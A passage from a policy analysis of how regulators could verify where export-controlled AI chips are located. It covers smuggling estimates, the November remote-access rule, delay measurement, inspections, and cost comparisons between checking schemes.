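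An end-user statement from before the export is no longer enough either. A data center that began with permitted customers may need a license years later if it starts to provide more than the threshold to Chinese customers, even if its current owner took no part in the original sale. Data centers already above the threshold on 19 November 2026 have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

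The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports certain information. This will give BIS more operator attestations about chips in those countries, but someone will still have to check them.

Cryptographic attestation does little to answer the new questions about customers. A chip can sign measurements of the software it is running, but its key cannot show who owns the company renting the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors check how much capacity each cloud provider has supplied to its customers. They rate this "medium" for effectiveness. The auditor relies on the provider's records rather than on the chip, and the provider relies on what its customers disclose about their owners.

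## Which methods work for chips already sold?

The AI chips now in use were not designed to prove where they are, and it is too late to redesign them. A verifier's options depend mostly on who has the chip. Some chips have known owners who are willing to help, some have known owners who are not, and smugglers have diverted the rest to holders unknown to regulators.

### How many chips are already out there?

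Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same power, because one new chip can replace several old ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts worldwide sales by five large vendors at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by about the start of 2026. Epoch AI's figures on smuggling imply a stock closer to 22 million at the end of 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI numbers for July 2026 that work out to about 44 million, although they may include sites under construction. All these totals include chips in the United States.

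*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continues and owners retire nothing, the chips in existence today will provide 40% of the world's AI computing power in a year and 16% in two years. A mechanism that works only on new chips could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power fairly quickly, but it would never cover the chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

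The main estimate of those diverted chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Two earlier estimates came from CNAS and from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology:

| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million |

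CSET's figure of more than 450,000 fits the last of these. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by what each might sell in a year, which gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

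That agreement offers limited reassurance, because the ranges are wide and both calculations rely on a small number of news investigations. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the computing power in the allegations. The share of smuggling that becomes public is mostly a guess. Epoch AI assumed 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The three estimates are also not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS method.

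Customs data gives some outside support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth just $13.4 million, which shows how little of the trade appears in public records that name the chip. None of these figures covers 2026.

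### What each method needs

| Method | What a sold chip needs | Cooperative owner | Unwilling owner | Unknown holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver built into the chip | Impossible to add | No use | No use | No use |
| Receiver in the server or rack | A new part and an antenna | Locates the part | Easy to leave behind | No use |
| IP lookup | Contact with the seller's servers | Works | Works if the traffic is undisguised | Occasional leads |
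| Delay measurement | A firmware or software update | Works | Works only if the owner installs it | No use |
| On-site inspection | A serial-number record and access | Works | Needs pressure to get in | Needs an address first |
| Video call | A serial-number record and staff to film | Works | A refusal is a lead | No use |
| Return request | A serial-number record | Works | A missed deadline is a lead | No use |
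| Operator attestation | A list of serial numbers | Useful | Weak | No use |
| Tracker in the shipment | A place in the box before delivery | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Two rows of the table describe the same satellite or mobile receiver, one on the chip and the other in the server or rack. A receiver on the chip must be designed in before fabrication, so no H100 will have one. A technician can add a receiver to an existing server or rack, but can just as easily remove it and leave it behind when the chips are moved. A tamper-evident seal would reveal the removal only when someone inspected the seal.

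### Owners who cooperate

Delay measurement requires the chip to sign a challenge quickly, which it can do in ordinary software, in firmware (the low-level code that runs on the chip itself), or in dedicated hardware. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) summarizes CSET's comparison of the three. Software is the cheapest and least secure option, while dedicated hardware is the most secure but cannot cover chips already in the field. CSET recommends firmware as the compromise.

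A firmware update can only use hardware that the chip already has. CSET's design uses the chip's trusted execution environment, an isolated area that holds the attestation keys, and some chips under export control don't have one. Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the H100, so owners of the older A100 would probably have to rely on software signing or on visits. Hardware fingerprinting is also difficult to apply to installed chips, because someone would have to record each chip's fingerprints on site and be sure it was the right chip.

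Data centers that keep their chips off the internet cannot answer timed challenges. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says in *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* that such sites could instead use on-site audits, or certifications by US-headquartered companies that control the chips.

### Owners who are known but unwilling

An owner may refuse a check because customers demand secrecy, because it distrusts the US government, or because some of its chips are gone. An outsider can't tell these reasons apart. Methods that need an update or a new part depend on the owner to install it, and a dishonest owner can install it on only the chips it still has. A site with 8,000 of its 10,000 chips left could enroll all 8,000 and appear fully compliant to anyone who didn't know about the other 2,000.

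Owners with something to hide may also pretend to cooperate. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cites an investigation by The Information that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of diverted servers onto other servers before inspections. Serial-number records are therefore useful only as a first screen.

A large order size does not guarantee protection against smuggling either. Epoch AI quotes a report about a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, but the order's 2,400 chips are still in Epoch AI's table of alleged smuggling.

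An IP lookup needs no consent. For everything else, the verifier needs some hold over the owner.

### Chips whose holder is unknown

The remaining option for smuggled chips is to work backward from one that turns up, because a smuggler in Shenzhen will not install an update, let in an inspector or mail a chip to a US consulate. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and the sellers advertise. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. An investigator who gets a genuine serial number from a photograph, a seized server or a repair request can look up who bought that chip, then visit that buyer to ask about the rest of the order.

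Tracing chips through sales records requires no change to the chip, but the records must go past the first invoice, and those records are patchy. Caro (2026) notes in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of its fiscal 2025 revenue, or 18%, to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments there accounted for under 2%. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices. Shipping logs and server makers' records could fill part of the gap, and BIS could ask current owners to declare the chips they hold. If two owners declared the same serial number, that would also be a lead.

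### What silence means

A verifier can't infer anything from a chip that never reports unless a registry records that the chip exists, has the update and should be online.

Even with a registry, most chips that fail to report probably haven't been diverted. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that many data centers sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Suppose 100,000 registered chips should report every week, 500 of them have been diverted to China and don't report, and 3% of the others are idle, broken or disconnected. About 3,500 chips would then fail to report, and only one in seven of those would have been diverted.

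Comparing customers is more informative. If those 500 chips all came from one buyer's order of 600, about 84% of that buyer's chips would be silent, compared with 3% of other buyers' chips. A chip that reported for a year and then stopped is a better lead than one that never reported, because the owner of a chip that never reported may not have installed the update. Investigators can then ask the owner to produce a few of the silent chips.

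Fleet Intelligence still covers too few GPUs for a missing report to be evidence of anything. NVIDIA counts about 100,000 GPUs under it. Even if all of them were B200s, at roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would make up less than 1% of the July 2026 stock.

Comparing records can reveal a gap in chip counts without any signal from the chips. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia cataloged servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not show where those GPUs went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

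### What would make an owner cooperate?

Access to new chips is the strongest incentive. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so a cloud company that loses its place in the queue cannot easily replace it. Nvidia has begun to use this incentive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported in November 2026 that computing providers in the region must register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. The condition would work better if it listed the serial number of every chip the company had bought, because otherwise an owner could enroll the chips it still has and leave out the ones it has resold. The condition gives no incentive to a shell company that does not plan to order again.

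License terms could also reach chips already sold. The Chip Security Act may do little by itself for installed chips. The committee text that Rehman quotes applies to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". On the most natural reading, the requirement doesn't cover a chip that stays with its owner in Malaysia until someone moves it or passes it on. But BIS could make a license for the next shipment conditional on reports about chips from earlier ones. The November remote-access rule gives BIS more chances to set that condition because it extends licensing to five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule also requires some data centers to seek a license for remote customers they already serve, so BIS may be able to attach location checks to chips that arrived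 years ago.

Warranties are a weaker incentive. The Illinois supercomputing center recorded a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, which would make free replacement of a $30,000 chip worth about $135 a year. Support contracts cover more than replacement, and an honest company may value them. Gray-market buyers evidently do not need them, since Epoch AI estimates that these buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for chips that presumably come without support.

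Almost every owner wants software updates, but one customer can download a file and copy it to any number of machines, so download records could miss many chips. Nvidia could require each chip to prove its identity before it receives an update. That would inconvenience every honest customer, and withholding security fixes from chips that fail the check would leave vulnerable machines on the internet.

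The Chip Security Act, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, states only that it does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function. Under that wording, a company could still choose to impose the harshest penalty, a kill switch that stops a chip from working when it fails to report. The Action Fund says the Act forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes does not.

### Does tracking software create security holes?

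R Street argues that delay measurement would give attackers two new targets. One is the trusted execution environment, which is meant to protect customers' data even from the machine it runs on. R Street argues that giving it a network path for location checks would defeat that purpose. The other is the network of 39 to 500 landmark servers, which attackers could flood with traffic or deceive by manipulating delays. CSIS also reports the criticism that any chip that "calls home" could become a tool for surveillance or sabotage.

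The Action Fund replies that GPUs already have remote attestation, which Nvidia sells as a security feature, and that a location check would add a timed reply over the same channel. The owner would control the software, which would have no access to the models or data on the chip. Companies would hold the location records and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

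The reply is convincing on the basic mechanism, because the isolated area does not need its own network connection. The host server can pass the challenge in and the signature out, as it does for attestation today. An attack on the landmark servers would interrupt the checks without stopping the chips. But new firmware in the most sensitive part of a chip can contain mistakes, and a mistake in a widely used update would affect every chip that installed it. CSIS notes that the bill requires the Commerce Department to ensure that mandated mechanisms do not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. Outside researchers would need to examine the code before anyone could be confident that it introduced none.

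The objection also applies to fleet-management software, radio modules in servers and cameras in data halls, all of which put extra equipment or code inside the owner's defenses. It does not apply to IP lookups, which use existing connections, and hardly applies to an inspector with a list of serial numbers. Return requests raise a different security concern, because a foreign government would hold the owner's hardware for a day. A central registry would also need protection, since thieves could use it to find the chips.

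### Would buyers turn to other suppliers?

The commercial objection is that customers will avoid US chips if they suspect Washington can watch them. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that the Action Fund quotes, warns that tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive", and the Software & Information Industry Association has similar concerns. CSIS offers three precedents:

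- In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Officials cited claims by US experts that such chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. Nvidia denied that there were any backdoors.
- In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys the government could obtain. European and Asian firms advertised alternatives, and US companies lost business.
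- Spain, Portugal and Switzerland recently reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried about US control through its software.

The Action Fund answers that the Clipper chip let the government read private messages, whereas a location check would reveal only roughly where a chip is. It also argues that checks would increase exports, because a government that cannot track chips has to block sales to whole regions where smuggling is likely.

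The H20 case shows that suspicion alone can cause trouble, since no tracking mandate was in force and Nvidia denied having built anything of the kind. But it is weak evidence of how buyers in Malaysia or Brazil would react, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and had its own reasons to make the H20 look unsafe. The F-35 is a closer parallel for friendly governments, but an air force depends on US software and parts in wartime, while a chip that only signs challenges keeps working if the checks stop. Buyers also have few alternatives for now because advanced chips are scarce. If foreign rivals catch up, US companies could lose more sales because of a tracking mandate.

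This objection applies most strongly to secret trackers and to anything a buyer cannot switch off or examine. Inspections can also cause resentment, particularly if US officials demand entry to a government's data center, but the host knows when inspectors arrive and what they look at. Publishing the source code and letting owners control the update would address part of the concern about delay measurement, but would also make it easy for an unwilling owner to decline.

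## What does it cost to find a diverted chip with each method?

A verifier can't afford to use every method on every chip, so cost matters as much as security. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald expect the agency to remain short of resources even if Congress grants the request. In the comparisons below, finding a diverted chip means discovering that it is not at its documented location, and does not include recovering it.

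### CSET's simulation

CSET compared the cost-effectiveness of physical inspections and delay measurement, the only two methods that met its four criteria. It modeled each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurement in any scenario, Feldgoise told Tavenner.

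Cost per chip doesn't show how many chips a check finds. A check that costs $10,000 and finds 100 chips costs $100 per chip, while one that costs $1 million and finds 5,000 costs $200 per chip. But the second check finds 50 times as many chips, so an agency that wants to find most of the diverted chips may have to pay for it.

Running many scenarios also doesn't make up for doubtful inputs. A result that holds in all of them has been tested only across the ranges the researchers chose, and nobody knows the true value of some important inputs, such as how often smugglers would fool an inspector.

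Counting detected chips also leaves out deterrence. Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some smugglers by raising their costs, but says it is impossible to know how many. If smugglers fear a visit more than a timed message, the cost comparison undervalues visits.

### What delay measurement costs

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million, and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They propose that chip makers such as Nvidia or AMD pay for both, and consider the sums low compared with those companies' profits. At $30,000 per chip, $12.5 million would buy about 420 chips.

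In 2024, IAPS gave a lower estimate, expecting the whole system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still repeats that figure. IAPS assumed several dozen landmark servers at most, and tentatively estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. For 36 servers over three years, that comes to $270,000 to $810,000.

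At $6,500 per server, $2.5 million a year would pay for about 385 servers and $12.5 million for about 1,900. The newer estimate therefore implies a much denser network, more expensive servers, or both. An unsigned design note that builds on the IAPS report gives some support for a denser network. It cites experiments that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmark servers in Europe and 450 in the United States. It also calls for extra servers near the borders of restricted countries, for example in Taiwan and South Korea. Renting servers from cloud providers would cut the cost.

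A verifier could avoid most of that cost by using servers that already exist. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a way to narrow down where a rented GPU could be, using public measurement services such as RIPE Atlas. Of the 169 probes that responded, one reported a reply too fast to be possible from its registered location, so that location was presumably wrong. The method discards such outliers by looking for a location that fits as many probes as possible. This works for occasional errors, but volunteers host many of the probes, and a smuggler could volunteer too.

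These estimates cover firmware and servers, but not the work for data center owners and investigators. Owners would have to change their network settings, because data center firewalls typically block outside requests. Investigators would have to follow up on chips that fail the test but haven't been diverted. The design note suggests repeating the measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, which costs little and removes failures caused by temporary congestion.

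Transformer reports that industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association warned in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the tracking requirements could "come at too great a cost". A few million dollars a year is trivial for Nvidia, so if the warning is correct, most of the cost must come from lost sales or the burden on customers.

### Prices for the other methods

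A vehicle tracker contains a satellite receiver and a mobile modem, so its price is a rough guide to what both would cost in a server. AirPinpoint, a vendor of tracking products, compares two services for a fleet of 100 vehicles over three years. The cheaper one costs $15,000 for hardware and $108,000 for subscriptions, or $150 per tracker plus $30 a month for each. A plain modem with a data plan might cost less, since the subscription includes fleet-management software, but installing antennas in a data center would cost extra.

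At that price, putting a tracker in each of 12,500 eight-chip servers would cost about $5.1 million a year, which is more than the low estimate for a worldwide network of landmark servers. Putting one tracker at each of 100 sites would cost $41,000 a year, but someone could move the chips and leave the tracker behind.

Avellar and Grunewald assessed costs qualitatively and did not estimate the price of an inspection. BIS officers abroad averaged about 140 checks each in 2025. If keeping an officer abroad costs $500,000 a year, including housing and office space, each check costs about $3,600. A visit to a data center to test running chips takes longer, so $10,000 is a reasonable round estimate for one.

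| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware for delay measurement | Under $1 million, once | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Landmark servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Receiver and modem | $150, plus $30 a month | AirPinpoint, for vehicles |
| IP database license and part of an analyst's time | $50,000 a year | Assumption |
| Inspection visit | $10,000 | Assumption |

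### One hundred sites

Suppose 100 sites received 1,000 chips each, and ten of the sites have diverted half of their chips, so 5,000 chips are missing. The verifier has a complete list of serial numbers.

**Yearly visits.** At a site that has lost half its chips, an inspector who asks for ten chips at random has a 99.9% chance of picking at least one that is missing. A full count would then reveal the rest. Visiting all 100 sites costs $1 million and exposes practically all ten diverters, at $200 per missing chip. If half the diverters fool the inspector, the cost per missing chip found doubles to $400.

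**A cheap remote check.** An IP lookup costs $50,000 and catches only diverters who have not disguised their traffic. If there are three, it flags their sites and, by mistake, about one honest site. Visiting all four sites brings the total cost to $90,000 and confirms that 1,500 chips are missing, which works out to $60 per missing chip.

The lookup costs less than a third as much per chip found as the visits, but it fails to find 3,500 of the missing chips. Visiting the other 96 sites would find them for another $960,000, or $274 per chip. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm a diverted chip does.

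Delay measurement would cost $2.7 million a year if the verifier spends $2.5 million a year on servers and spreads $1 million for firmware over five years. Even if the measurements exposed all ten diverters, each missing chip would cost $540 to find, so visits would be the better value.

### Why visits win here but not in CSET's scenarios

A network of landmark servers costs about the same whether it checks 100,000 chips or a million, but the cost of visits rises with the number of sites. At the prices above, visits and delay measurement cost the same at 270 sites if the network is cheap, and at 1,270 if it is expensive. With 1,000 sites, visits would still cost $200 per missing chip, while delay measurement would cost between $54 and $254.

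Inspections weren't the cheapest method in any of CSET's scenarios, so CSET's inputs must have differed from this example's in at least one way. CSET may have assumed more expensive or less successful visits, a cheaper network, or larger fleets. Larger fleets would be realistic for a worldwide program, since companies have sold millions of AI chips.

The size of each site matters too, because an inspector needs about the same number of random checks at a large site as at a small one. The table below divides 100,000 chips among different numbers of sites. Each site has a 10% chance of having diverted half its chips, so the expected number of missing chips is always 5,000.

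| Number of sites | Chips per site | Cost of visiting all sites | Cost per missing chip found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | $1 million | $200 |
| 2,000 | 50 | $20 million | $4,000 |

Yearly visits to a very large campus are therefore good value, even though CSET's overall result favors delay measurement. Routine visits to thousands of small buyers are far too expensive.

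Both methods do badly when each diverter takes only a few chips. If the ten dishonest sites in the example had each diverted 1% of their chips, ten random checks per site would expose only about one of them. Each missing chip would cost about $105,000 to find, more than the chip itself. Small diversions would also be hard to detect by measuring delay. If 3% of a site's chips are idle or broken, about 30 already don't respond, and ten more would hardly stand out. This matters less if, as Feldgoise says, the goal of enforcement is to disrupt large smuggling rings rather than prevent every diversion.

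### Avellar and Grunewald's ratings

Avellar and Grunewald rate methods by how well established they are, how effective they are, and how much access they require:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
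| Video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay measurement | Novel | High | Not invasive |

They also rate four checks on customers and their use of the chips, none of them above "medium" for effectiveness. A method rated "high" is hard to evade for all three kinds of adversary they consider: state-linked buyers with large resources, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. A sophisticated evader can get around a "medium" method, and one with moderate resources can defeat a "low" method without help.

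Delay measurement is the only method with the best rating for both effectiveness and access, but both ratings look generous. An evader can defeat it by taking over a landmark server or extracting a chip's key, so "medium" effectiveness would fit Avellar and Grunewald's definition better against a state-linked buyer. A "not invasive" method is supposed to use only public or already reported information and need no further access to the owner's systems. Delay measurement doesn't fit that description because it requires new firmware and regular messages from the chip.

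### When two checks miss the same diverters

Avellar and Grunewald accept that an evader can defeat any single method, but argue that the costs to evaders "compound when mechanisms are used together". How much they compound depends on whether the methods fail in the same cases. If the first check misses a share *m* of diverters, and the second misses a share *q* of those, then

*share missed by both* = *m* × *q*

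Suppose each of two checks misses half of all diverters, and let *q* be the share of diverters missed by the first check that the second also misses. If the checks fail independently, *q* is one half and together they miss a quarter of diverters. If every deception that defeats the first also defeats the second, *q* is 1 and they still miss half, so the second check adds nothing. If no deception defeats both, *q* is zero and they miss nobody.

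| Two checks | What could defeat both | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|
| IP lookup and delay measurement | A stolen key combined with a false address | Low |
| Video walkthrough and a visit to read labels | Replica servers | High |
| Delay measurement and a visit to collect signatures | Stolen keys | Low, unless the owner has the keys |
| Any two checks that use the same list of chips | Leaving diverted chips off the list | High |

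An IP lookup and a delay measurement work well together. A distant gateway that makes a chip's IP address look right also slows the chip's reply, so an evader has to defeat each check separately.

The same deception may defeat both delay measurement and a visit. Suppose 500 chips never answer, and the owner says they are still in boxes. An inspector who only reads the labels on 500 replicas in the warehouse will confirm that story. Switching on a few of the servers during the visit could reveal the replicas.

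Repeating the same kind of visit may add little, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for two inspections.

### Visits after a warning

Avellar and Grunewald suggest measuring delay continuously and corroborating it with occasional video inspections. Inspectors check only high-risk buyers and sites where something looks wrong. This saves a great deal of money, but the multiplication above does not apply, because it assumes that both checks cover every site. If inspectors check only sites where delay measurement has raised a warning, they never inspect the diverters it missed.

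The table shows how much difference this makes for the 100 sites. We assume that the remote check flags five of the ten diverters and nine of the 90 honest sites, that the two checks fail independently, and that a site is cleared if it passes a visit. In the last row, inspectors also visit 20 high-risk sites that the remote check did not flag, including half of the diverters it missed. The costs are for visits only, and the table leaves out video.

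| Scheme | Visits | Cost of visits | Diverters caught if visits miss half | Diverters caught if visits miss a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to all sites, no remote check | 100 | $1 million | 5 | 9 |
| Both checks at all sites, either one counts | 100 | $1 million | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Visits only after a warning | 14 | $140,000 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Visits after a warning and to 20 high-risk sites | 34 | $340,000 | 3.75 | 6.75 |

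Visiting only after a warning costs the least per diverter caught, but it can't catch more than the five that the remote check flags, so the scheme also needs the high-risk visits. With good inspections, they raise the expected catch from 4.5 diverters to 6.75, and the visits still cost about a third as much as visiting every site.

Making visits more thorough can catch more diverters for less money than adding visits. If a visit that misses only a tenth of diverters cost twice as much as a weaker one, 14 of them would cost $280,000 and catch 4.5 diverters. The 34 weaker visits would cost $340,000 and catch 3.75.

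The method in the second row catches more partly because a warning still counts after the site passes a visit. The verifier could apply the same rule in the layered scheme and keep a case open until the owner explains the warning, but the nine honest sites would then stay under suspicion longer.

The least realistic assumption here is probably that the remote check and the inspection fail independently. A diverter careful enough to defeat the remote check is likely to be good at fooling inspectors too. The five diverters that the remote check flags would then be the careless ones, and inspectors might catch all five rather than half of them. The scheme would look very successful because nearly every dishonest site that inspectors visited would fail, but the five careful diverters would remain undetected. To estimate how many diverters it is missing, BIS would have to visit some sites chosen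 at random, including sites where every remote check looks normal, and test chips that are running there.
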